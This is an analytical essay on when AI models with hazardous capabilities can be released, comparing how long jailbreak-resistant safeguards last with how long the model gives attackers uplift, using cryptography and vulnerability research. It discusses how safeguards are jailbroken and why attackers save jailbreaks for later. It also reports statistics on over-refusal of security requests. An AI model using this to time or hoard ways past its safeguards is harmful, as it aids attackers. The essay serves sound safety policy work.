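# Time-bounded security arguments for deploying AI models with hazardous capabilities

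## What a time-bounded security argument says

A time-bounded security argument is a case for releasing an AI model with hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The premise is that someone will probably get past the model's protections eventually. On this reasoning, release is acceptable if the protections hold for as long as the model would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Cryptographers reason similarly when they choose a key that will resist attack for as long as the data must stay secret.

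The protections are called safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers), check identities, ban accounts and monitor use. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also covers earlier measures, such as filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

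A developer could avoid the problem by keeping a hazardous model to itself. Anthropic came close to doing so in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Anthropic argued in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the skills an attacker wants are largely the ones that help defenders secure software and biologists design drugs. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. More than 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch, so withholding the model would have prevented a lot of ordinary use to block a small part of it. Anthropic also gave trusted defenders the same model with some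 safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic earns money from general release, so its account of the trade-off is not neutral.

Developers can withhold a model when its safeguards fall short. In November 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Developers that hold models back need some rule for deciding when the safeguards are good enough.

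### Why nobody expects perfect safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, formally defines a universal jailbreak as a procedure that turns any question into a new input, which the protected model then answers as the unprotected model would have answered the original question. The procedure must be either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

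Real jailbreaks tend to fall short of that definition. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes tests of early classifiers in which jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than the unprotected model gave. On one question, the jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 points on a scoring rubric, compared with 9.6 for the unprotected model. Jailbreaks therefore vary in how universal they are and in how much they help an attacker.

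Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are almost certainly harmless, as a margin of safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak as minor if it only unlocks requests within this margin. The same post calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, and the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually.

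A defender and an attacker may type the same request, so a classifier strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop defenders, and any looser setting leaves gaps. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can make the risks of AI very small but never "precisely zero". Companies that sell models have an interest in a standard below perfection, but outside evidence also supports this view. The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within a brief first round of testing. If Amodei is right, the useful question about a set of safeguards is how long they last.

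### Uplift, and what it is measured against

Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success beyond what existing tools allow. If an attacker would succeed with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Clymer and colleagues do the same for expected damage, subtracting the estimated yearly harm without the model from the estimated yearly harm with it deployed.

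The argument depends heavily on what counts as "already available", and Anthropic has used two different baselines. Its 2025 safeguards report, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, measured uplift, the harm that AI adds, relative to a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. Against that fixed baseline, a model's uplift does not shrink when other companies publish equally capable models. A later draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity instead measured uplift against the tools that exist at the time of assessment. Its worked example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, would have given attackers substantial uplift. A present-day model that does the same thing scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

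A time-bounded argument needs this moving baseline because without it there would be no window of uplift, the period after release in which the unprotected model would still give attackers significant uplift. The window can close because defenders repair what the model would have helped to attack, or because rival models catch up. The most important rivals are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open-weight ones.

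### The argument in steps

Write W for the length of the window of uplift. Write D for the jailbreak delay, the calendar time from release until people who would misuse the model hold a working universal jailbreak. The argument then has three premises:

1. With its safeguards off, the model would give attackers significant uplift for a time W after release, and little after that.
2. The safeguards keep a working universal jailbreak out of the hands of people who would misuse the model for a time D after release.
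3. D is longer than W, with enough confidence given how bad the harm could be.

It follows that the developer may release the model behind those safeguards, at least as far as this one capability is concerned. Both D and W are uncertain, so the third premise is really a claim about probability:

P(D > W) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the chance of failure that the developer or its regulator will tolerate. They have to judge how much harm is at stake and how much good the release would do, because the argument itself does not set ε. A value that seems reasonable for ordinary computer crime might look reckless for a pathogen.

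The second premise also assumes that only universal jailbreaks matter. This has some support for weapons, since Anthropic's 2025 report predicts that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which a narrow jailbreak would not supply. But the report acknowledges that protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance. The assumption seems even weaker in cybersecurity, where an attacker may need only one new, critical flaw in widely deployed software. Under the draft severity scale, a single output of that kind can justify a higher rating by itself, even when the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

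### Getting the delay right

It is easy to put the wrong number in for D.

Red-teamers, the people who attack a developer's safeguards on its behalf, usually report results in hours of work, whereas D is measured in calendar time. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on early classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four managed all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. This is strong protection compared with jailbreaks that anyone could copy from the internet, but 50 hours is little more than one person's working week. In the bug bounty on Fable 5, which pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but 25 people working full time would reach 1,000 hours in a week.

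Other safeguards have the opposite effect, since bans and identity checks can spread a few hours of work over a much longer period. Clymer and colleagues propose testing bans separately and adding the resulting delay to each red-teamer's total. This gives a better estimate of effort, but converting effort into a date also requires knowing how many people will try, how skilled they are and how motivated they are.

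D also does not end when someone first finds a jailbreak. Attackers may have it within hours if the finder posts it online, or never if the finder reports it and the developer fixes it. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share jailbreaks need not be misusers, and Anthropic's 2025 report treats publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat, ahead of attackers building their own. The draft severity scale has a separate axis for this, "discoverability", on which a technique that is already public gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

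Attackers can also find a jailbreak and save it for later. The commentary *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a toy model to analyze that choice. The chance that a saved jailbreak still works halves every h months, while the payoff from using it rises as AI models improve. If h is 12 months and capabilities double every 4.3 months, the best time to use the jailbreak is about 13 months after discovery. This result depends on the toy model's assumptions, including that attackers plan their timing carefully. Even so, the possibility of saved jailbreaks makes D harder to estimate. If a technique saved from an earlier model still works on the new one, the attacker has a jailbreak on the day of release, so D is zero, and the developer may not learn of it for months.

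Then there is the temptation to compare averages. Suppose the average delay is 12 months and the window of uplift is 6. The safeguards seem to last twice as long as they need to. But suppose also that discovery comes at a constant rate, so that each month without a break leaves the same chance of one in the next. The chance of a break inside the window is then

1 − e^(−6/12) ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. This is an illustration and not an estimate for any real model. Under the same assumption, bringing the chance of an early break down to 5% would take an average delay of nearly ten years.

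This result depends heavily on the constant rate. If the delay always fell between 10 and 14 months, the average would still be 12, but the chance of a break inside the window would be zero. Real rates probably vary, since many curious users attack a new model in its first days and later repairs may make breaks less frequent. The argument needs the probability of early breaks, and the average alone gives almost no information about that. Timing within the window also matters, because a jailbreak that reaches attackers in the first week leaves them nearly six months of uplift, while one that reaches them in the last week leaves them days.

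### Hosted and downloadable models

All of this concerns hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can see users' requests and the model's answers, and can change the safeguards at any time. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, adjusting a classifier to fix a vulnerability can often take 1 to 10 days, though a deeper flaw may take weeks or months. As a last resort, the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did for every user of Fable 5 in June 2026 after a government order.

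A downloadable model offers none of this. People who download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior, can remove any safeguard, and the developer can't repair or recall their copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by the nonprofit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the test. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own hosted service, but they don't apply to downloaded copies.

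D is therefore close to zero for a downloadable model with hazardous capabilities, so a time-bounded argument cannot justify releasing it. The release needs a different defence, such as the argument that wide access strengthens society's protections more than it helps attackers. Clymer and colleagues leave that argument out of scope. Open-weight models still matter to the argument about hosted ones, because their progress affects when W ends. A hosted model can also suddenly become downloadable if someone steals its weights, and the strength of its classifiers then no longer matters.

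### Where opinions divide

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about release. Some think good evidence that the safeguards will outlast the uplift is enough. Others would count the delay only if the developer also monitors for failing safeguards and can bring the risk back down within a grace period, the time it allows itself between detecting a problem and fixing it. Critics reject delay altogether as a basis for release because they consider the estimates too weak given the harm at stake.

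Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact: whether anyone can measure the delay before release, how long the uplift lasts, and whether a developer can notice a jailbreak and act in time. Someone who doubts the measurements but trusts the developer to react in time will lean towards the second view. Anyone who doubts both has little basis for supporting a release, unless the window turns out to be very short.

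## How cryptographers and vulnerability researchers reason about time to compromise

An attacker with enough time can break almost any cipher (a method of scrambling data with a secret key) by trying every possible key. Cryptographers therefore design ciphers so that this search takes longer than the data needs to stay secret. Vulnerability researchers ask a similar question, with much less theory to guide them, about how long it will take someone to find one of a product's unreported flaws. The time-bounded argument for AI models is modeled on the cryptographic one, but most of the evidence for it is more like the evidence about software flaws.

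### Choosing a key that outlasts the secret

Security life is how long a piece of protected data must stay secret. It may be a few weeks for a company's unpublished results and several decades for a medical record. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys and the work of trying them all. Cryptographers can work out the key length they need from the security life and a forecast of attackers' computing power.

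Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this into a procedure in 2001. They started from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that dates from 1977, and assumed that it gave businesses adequate protection until 1982. They also assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. To keep the same level of protection, a key must then grow by 12/18 + 1/10, or about 0.77, bits a year. For data that must stay secret until year y:

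key length in bits = 56 + 0.77 × (y − 1982)

Suppose a firm encrypts a contract in 2000 and needs it to stay secret for 20 years. The firm should use a key of at least 86 bits, which includes about 29 bits added to cover the 38 years from 1982 to 2020.

Estimating how long public-key systems will stay secure requires more guesswork. These systems let anyone lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. They rely on mathematical problems that seem hard, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, so attackers benefit from better mathematics as well as faster machines. Lenstra and Verheul judged that new factoring methods had helped attackers about as much as new hardware over the previous 25 years. For RSA, the best-known public-key system, they therefore assumed that better methods would keep halving the attacker's work every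 18 months, which gives a minimum key length of 1,881 bits for 2020. Elliptic-curve systems had no comparable record of progress to extrapolate, so Lenstra and Verheul gave two minimum key lengths for 2020. They recommended 161 bits if no new mathematics was expected and 188 bits if it was expected to arrive as fast as it had for RSA.

"Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes" errs towards keys that are too long, so it usually underestimates the work an attack would take. It also does not treat the largest key publicly broken as the limit of what attackers can do, because it assumes that unpublished work is many years ahead. It illustrates this with an anecdote about Michael Wiener, who in 1993 designed a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours. In the anecdote, after he presented the design at a conference, someone offered him a similar machine that was already five years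 old, for 85% of the cost.

Cryptographers can calculate the probability of an early break as well as the average time to one, and the condition P(D > W) ≥ 1 − ε requires that probability. An attacker who searches a hundredth of a cipher's keys has a 1% chance of finding the right one. With the best published general attack on elliptic curves, an attacker must do a tenth of the expected work to have the same chance.

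The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) distinguishes the security life of data, the period for which it must stay secret, from the "algorithm security lifetime", the period for which a cipher with a given key size is expected to remain secure. It recommends against encrypting data with an algorithm whose lifetime will end before the data's security life does. If an algorithm's lifetime ends on December 31, 2050, data that must stay secret for ten years should not be encrypted with it after 2040.

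That end date is a forecast, and NIST warns that newly discovered weaknesses or unexpected computing power can bring it forward. Earlier versions of the guidance measured each algorithm's strength by the number of operations needed to break it. In the draft, NIST acknowledges that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have brought this practice into question. The draft now also includes broader security categories, according to the list of changes published with it (NIST, 2025).

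### Mosca's inequality

An organisation that needs years to replace a cipher has to start well before the date it must stop using it. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) makes this point about large quantum computers, which would break today's public-key systems. Organisations have to migrate before anyone builds one, and earlier still if their data needs long-term confidentiality, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. NIST tells agencies to assume that outsiders who could have accessed their encrypted data may have kept a copy.

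Mosca's inequality puts this into three numbers. Let x be the security life of the data in years, y the years that migration will take, and z the years until a code-breaking machine exists. The organisation is too late if

x + y > z

Suppose that in 2026 a hospital has records that must stay secret for 10 years, that migrating to a new cipher will take 8 years, and that a machine able to break the old cipher will arrive in 15. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 18 years, which is longer than the 15 years before the machine arrives. Records that the hospital encrypts today are safe, because they stop being sensitive in 2036 and the machine arrives in 2041. But the hospital will use the old cipher until 2034, and anything it encrypts after 2031 will still be sensitive in 2041. Three years of records are therefore exposed to anyone who copies them. To avoid this, the hospital would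 have had to start migrating in 2023.

If the records had to stay secret for 20 years, x alone would exceed z. Anyone who copied records encrypted today could then read them before the 20 years were up, and no later migration could prevent that.

The hospital decides x and can plan y, but z is less reliable because it depends on research that nobody controls. The inequality therefore seems more useful for deciding how early to start than for showing that an organisation is safe.

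### How these estimates have failed

In August 1977, Martin Gardner challenged readers of his *Scientific American* column to factor a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. He reported an estimate by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that this would take about 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in April 1994, after eight months. A single PC from around 2000 would have needed at most about eleven years to do the same work, based on Lenstra and Verheul's figures.

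Part of the error was a miscalculation. In early 1978 Rivest and his co-inventors, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, published a table that gives 3.8 billion years for a much longer, 200-digit number on slower assumed hardware. The volunteers also used a factoring method that did not exist in 1977 and pooled their computers over the internet. The 1977 estimate treated both the best algorithm of the day and the speed of a single fast machine as fixed.

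The forecasts for DES were good, but institutions were slow to act on them. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a $20 million machine that would find a key in about 12 hours, and a 1980 correction changed this to $50 million and two days. Lenstra and Verheul used their 18-month rule to project the corrected design forward and estimated that a million-dollar machine in 1993 would take six hours, close to Wiener's figure of 3.5 hours. The US government nevertheless renewed DES as a standard that year.

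Public demonstrations followed. In 1997 a search run over the internet found a DES key in about four months. In 1998 a purpose-built machine, with hardware costing about $130,000, found one in 56 hours. In January 1999 the same machine, working with a network of volunteers' computers, found one in just over 22 hours. The trend was easy to extrapolate because all of these attacks tried keys until one worked.

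SIKE, a public-key system meant to withstand quantum computers, was broken without any warning from trends in computing power. Its smallest version was supposed to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher, and in July 2022 NIST kept it as a candidate for standardisation. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The attack used a theorem from 1997.

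Lenstra and Verheul's formula covers only gradual improvement in attacks. They cautioned that "a single bright idea" could make a popular system much weaker than expected or destroy it, as had happened to an earlier family of public-key systems in the 1980s.

AI systems have started to supply such ideas. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate of 0.77 bits a year, attackers would have needed about 34 years of better hardware and bigger budgets to gain as much.

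HAWK is not in use, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. Anthropic's other main result concerns AES, the cipher that replaced DES. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. That version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. Full AES is unaffected, and even against the weakened version, the attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

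In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer rates the HAWK attack as important and the AES one as a small step. The HAWK attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools specialists already had. The cryptographer expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately make them messy, but is less confident about public-key systems because too few people have studied the underlying problems for anyone to be certain no better attack exists. If that is right, a long record without a break is weaker evidence of security when few people have looked for one, and cheap AI labour could end such records abruptly.

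### How long software flaws stay hidden

Software has no equivalent of key length, so researchers can only collect histories of flaws and treat them as a population, much as an actuary treats human lives. These histories are hard to get. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) described public research on secret flaws as sparse.

The most detailed study is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It examines zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. A private group of vulnerability researchers gave RAND its 2002–2016 records of 207 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of such flaws. The group withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because they were sensitive for current operations.

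In one part of their study, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits to estimate how long a flaw stays secret after someone finds it. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too low an estimate. They instead used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts each flaw as surviving until the last date it was known to be secret.

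Half of the vulnerabilities Ablon and Bogart studied stayed secret for at least 5.07 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53. They estimated an average of 6.9 years, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8. They had to extrapolate the average because the data ended before the longest-lived flaws became public.

These numbers help test the constant rate of discovery assumed in the earlier 12-month example. If flaws became public at a constant rate, after 6.9 years on average, a quarter would be public within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three-quarters within 9.6. The last two figures are close to what Ablon and Bogart found. However, the first quarter became public sooner than a constant rate predicts, and early failures matter most to a time-bounded argument.

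Ablon and Bogart also looked for features that could identify the short-lived flaws in advance. They compared types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, and found no statistically significant difference in lifespan. The sample was small, so they could have missed a real effect. Still, someone holding one of these exploits could have quoted the group's average lifespan but would have had little basis for a more specific estimate.

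#### Rediscovery

Anyone who keeps a flaw secret runs the risk that someone else will find it and may publish or use it. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.8% of a stockpile in a typical year. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40%.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that a second person independently reports 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days.

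The two studies observed different people. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted flaws that people had chosen to report in heavily examined products. RAND compared a private collection of flaws with those that became public, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private researchers look for different flaws and use different techniques. The gap between the studies' results may also be smaller than it seems. If flaws become public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% do so each year. This is well above 5.8%, probably because the survival analysis left out 80 exploits, including some in products their makers had abandoned.

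Both studies miss people who find a flaw and don't disclose it, so the true rediscovery rate is probably higher. The data also comes from a period when people did most of the searching. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it tried, so rates from before 2017 are a doubtful guide to the present.

#### The first flaw in a new product

RAND measures time from when a researcher already has the flaw. The jailbreak delay for a model's safeguards starts at the model's release, so it more closely resembles the time until someone finds the first flaw in a new product.

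In most of the software releases examined in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Sandy Clark, Stefan Frei and colleagues, 2010), the wait for the first reported flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, even though the easiest flaws to find were all still there at the start. The paper calls this early quiet period the honeymoon and attributes it to unfamiliarity. Attackers need time to learn how a new product works, and become faster once they have. The paper also found that code carried over from older versions accounted for many of the flaws and sped up their discovery, because attackers already knew that code.

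A low rate of discovery in the first few months may therefore show only that attackers are still learning. Projecting that rate forward would be a mistake, because it may rise once the first flaw is known.

#### Modelling the attacker's progress

Other researchers have tried to calculate a time to compromise directly. Miles McQueen and colleagues, in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2006), divide an attack on a computer system into three cases. The attacker may already have an exploit for one of the system's known flaws, which takes about a day to use. The attacker may know of a flaw but still have to obtain or write an exploit, at about six days a try. Failing both, the attacker has to wait for a new flaw or find one, which takes much longer. The expected time is

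T = t₁P + t₂(1 − P)(1 − u) + t₃(1 − P)u

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the three cases, P is the chance that the attacker already has a working exploit, and u is the chance that the attempt to make one from known flaws fails. P rises with the number of known flaws in the system and with the attacker's skill.

McQueen and colleagues applied the model to an industrial control system before and after security improvements. The number of flaws fixed was a poor guide to the time gained. The improvements removed 86% of the system's known flaws, but the easiest route for an attacker ran through a component that lost only 42% of its flaws. The time to compromise that component rose by only 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill.

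The model is weakest in its estimate of t₃, the time to find a new flaw. The other two times could be estimated from experience with known flaws, but t₃ had to be estimated from general rates of discovery. It matters most for well-maintained systems, which have few known flaws left.

### What carries over to model safeguards

| | Cipher | Software | Safeguards on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
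| Best attack | Published and studied, sometimes for decades | Unknown until someone finds a flaw | Unknown until someone finds a jailbreak |
| Measure of effort | Computer operations | Researchers' time | Red-teamers' time |
| Adding protection | Each extra bit doubles a key search | Fixes remove some of an unknown number of flaws | Stricter classifiers add an unknown amount of delay |
| After a break | Data that attackers have copied stays exposed | Users must install a fix | The developer can change the safeguards for everyone |

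Cryptographers judge a cipher's strength by the best known attack and the number of operations it takes. Outsiders can check both, but neither is available for an AI model's safeguards. An attacker who has searched a hundredth of a cipher's keys knows there was a 1% chance of finding the right one. A red team that has spent 1,000 hours on a model doesn't know what share of the possible jailbreaks it has tried, because nobody can list them. How much it achieves in an hour also depends on who is on the team, while an operation is about the same amount of work whoever runs the computer.

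Safeguards are therefore much more like software with undiscovered flaws than like a cipher, but the statistics from software don't transfer easily. RAND had 127 histories, and far fewer models have both strong safeguards and a long public record. Developers also keep changing those safeguards, so data from one model may describe safeguards that are no longer in use.

RAND's median of five years measures how long an attacker can keep a flaw secret, so a longer life is worse for the defender. A developer could easily misread it as a sign that safeguards will last. The corresponding figure for a model is how long a private jailbreak keeps working. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses the RAND result this way, as a comparison for attackers who save their techniques. The result doesn't measure how long it will take to find the first jailbreak.

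The honeymoon finding seems more directly useful. If familiarity drives discovery, a new model behind old classifiers should have a shorter quiet period than one behind new classifiers, because attackers will already have practised on the old ones. This is an inference from ordinary software, and it could fail if the developer has used earlier attacks to improve the classifiers.

Unlike encryption on data that an attacker has already copied, safeguards on a hosted model can be strengthened later. Unless the weights are stolen, an attacker who saves a jailbreak must still use it on the developer's service, which the developer may have changed since. Such changes can't undo any help the attacker has already received.

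Estimates for one safeguard can also miss how the whole system fails. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that, in their experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords, and rarely from inadequate key size. The same could easily be true of a model with strong classifiers but identity checks that accept a stolen account.

The largest difference is that the owner of a secret chooses how long it must stay protected (its security life), while a developer can't choose the window of uplift. In Mosca's inequality, only z is beyond the organisation's control, whereas a developer has to forecast both D and W.

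Cryptographers can also allow for bad forecasts by using longer keys. Twenty extra bits make a key search about a million times longer, which adds 26 years of protection at Lenstra and Verheul's rate, and a cipher like AES needs little extra computation to use a longer key. An AI developer who wants a comparable margin has to make the classifiers stricter, which blocks more legitimate users and delays attackers by an amount that nobody can calculate in advance.

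## The case for release when safeguards outlast the uplift

The time-bounded argument implies that making a classifier stricter is worthwhile only while the added strictness changes what attackers can do.

Suppose a criminal asks a hosted model to find a flaw in a company's web server, and a classifier blocks the request. If a model that anyone can download would find the flaw just as quickly, the criminal loses only a few minutes by switching to it, so the block protects nobody. The classifier also inconveniences the company's security team, because it blocks the same request when they make it.

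Blocking an attacker can at best reduce their chance of success from p₁, with the model, to p₀, without it. Once the two are equal, even a perfect safeguard prevents no attacks, but it still hinders legitimate users as much as before. The developer should therefore guard a hazardous capability closely while the uplift is large and relax the safeguards once it is gone. Safeguards still need to be strong at release, because that is usually when a model far ahead of its rivals gives the most uplift.

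Refusals can greatly hinder defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports testing the company's models on advanced security requests, such as getting around a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for approved security professionals, completed 95.0%. The test covered only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how often models refuse ordinary security work. Still, companies hire people to attack their systems in these ways, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

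The claim that stricter safeguards bring no gain in safety holds only if the model no longer provides uplift. An alternative that takes more skill, time or money to use is not a full substitute for the model, so the claim depends heavily on how evaluators measure what attackers already have.

### Grading a jailbreak against existing tools

Anthropic proposed a way to make this comparison in 2026, in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it, according to Quartz (2026). Graders score each jailbreak on four axes:

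| Axis | Question for the grader | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | The model does most of the work |
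| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | It is already public |

The total puts the jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise the result, for example when the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

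If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Even a public, easy-to-use jailbreak that works on every kind of request is CJS-0 if the model is no better than the tools attackers already have. So once the model no longer provides uplift, it doesn't matter on this scale how long the safeguards last.

On this scale, a jailbreak can also receive the top score for capability gain if it greatly speeds up experts who could eventually have done the work themselves. By the same reasoning, a model would still provide some uplift if the open-weight alternative were slow or difficult to use.

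In the earlier Log4Shell example, the rating drops to CJS-0 once other tools can find the flaw, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Log4Shell could still do damage on unpatched servers, but the jailbreak adds nothing to that danger.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. As other models improve, this rule should block fewer requests without anyone rewriting it.

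Anthropic does not make all of its blocks depend on what rival models can do. For example, Fable 5's classifiers are also meant to stop requests to build ransomware, whatever rival models can do. This is consistent with the case for time-bounded release. Defenders have little use for new ransomware, so blocking it barely hinders them and there is little reason to stop.

The scale gives only limited support to the wider argument. Graders apply it to jailbreaks that someone has already found, so it can't predict when the next one will arrive. It also covers only cybersecurity, where rare skills quickly become routine. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise says that a capability that seems advanced now may later be commonplace among defenders.

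### Two ways the uplift can end

Log4Shell lost most of its usefulness to attackers because defenders learned to detect and fix it. Uplift can also disappear because attackers get an equally good model elsewhere, which is much worse.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without a new model and a 10% chance with it. The uplift is 8 percentage points. If defenders repair the flaws that the model would have found, the chance of success with the model falls to 2%. If a rival releases a similar model without safeguards, the chance of success without the new model rises to 10%. The uplift is zero in both cases, but attacks are five times as likely to succeed in the second.

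A model can stop providing uplift because defences have improved or because the same capability has become available elsewhere. For a developer deciding whether to release, the result is the same, since its own model adds nothing to the danger. The difference matters greatly to everyone else, because the danger remains if defences haven't improved. The case for time-bounded release is therefore much stronger if people use the delay to improve them.

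In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the falling cost of matching any given level of AI performance. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. Keeping a fixed capability away from attackers forever would take increasingly invasive controls, and they would work less and less well.

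An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that people will misuse AI, but notes that even nuclear controls, which had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner proposes instead treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could rework their security, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers have anything as good. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly.

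The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay a capability's wide availability and to forecast the capability sooner so that preparations can start earlier. Safeguards on a hosted model help with the delay, letting the public use the model while attackers wait for an unprotected equivalent.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a more general account, defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Three kinds of measure can do this, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying their effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, criminal penalties might deter the attackers, software fixes might stop the attack, and backups might help the hospital recover. They argue that restricting access gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced models, and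 that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. AI might advance so fast that society faces several new threats at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. The time needed also varies between threats. A software company can fix a serious flaw in days, while vaccine factories take years to build, so a delay that is useful in cybersecurity may achieve little against a pathogen.

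### Marginal risk in Anthropic's policy

In 2023, Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a framework for handling models with hazardous capabilities, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

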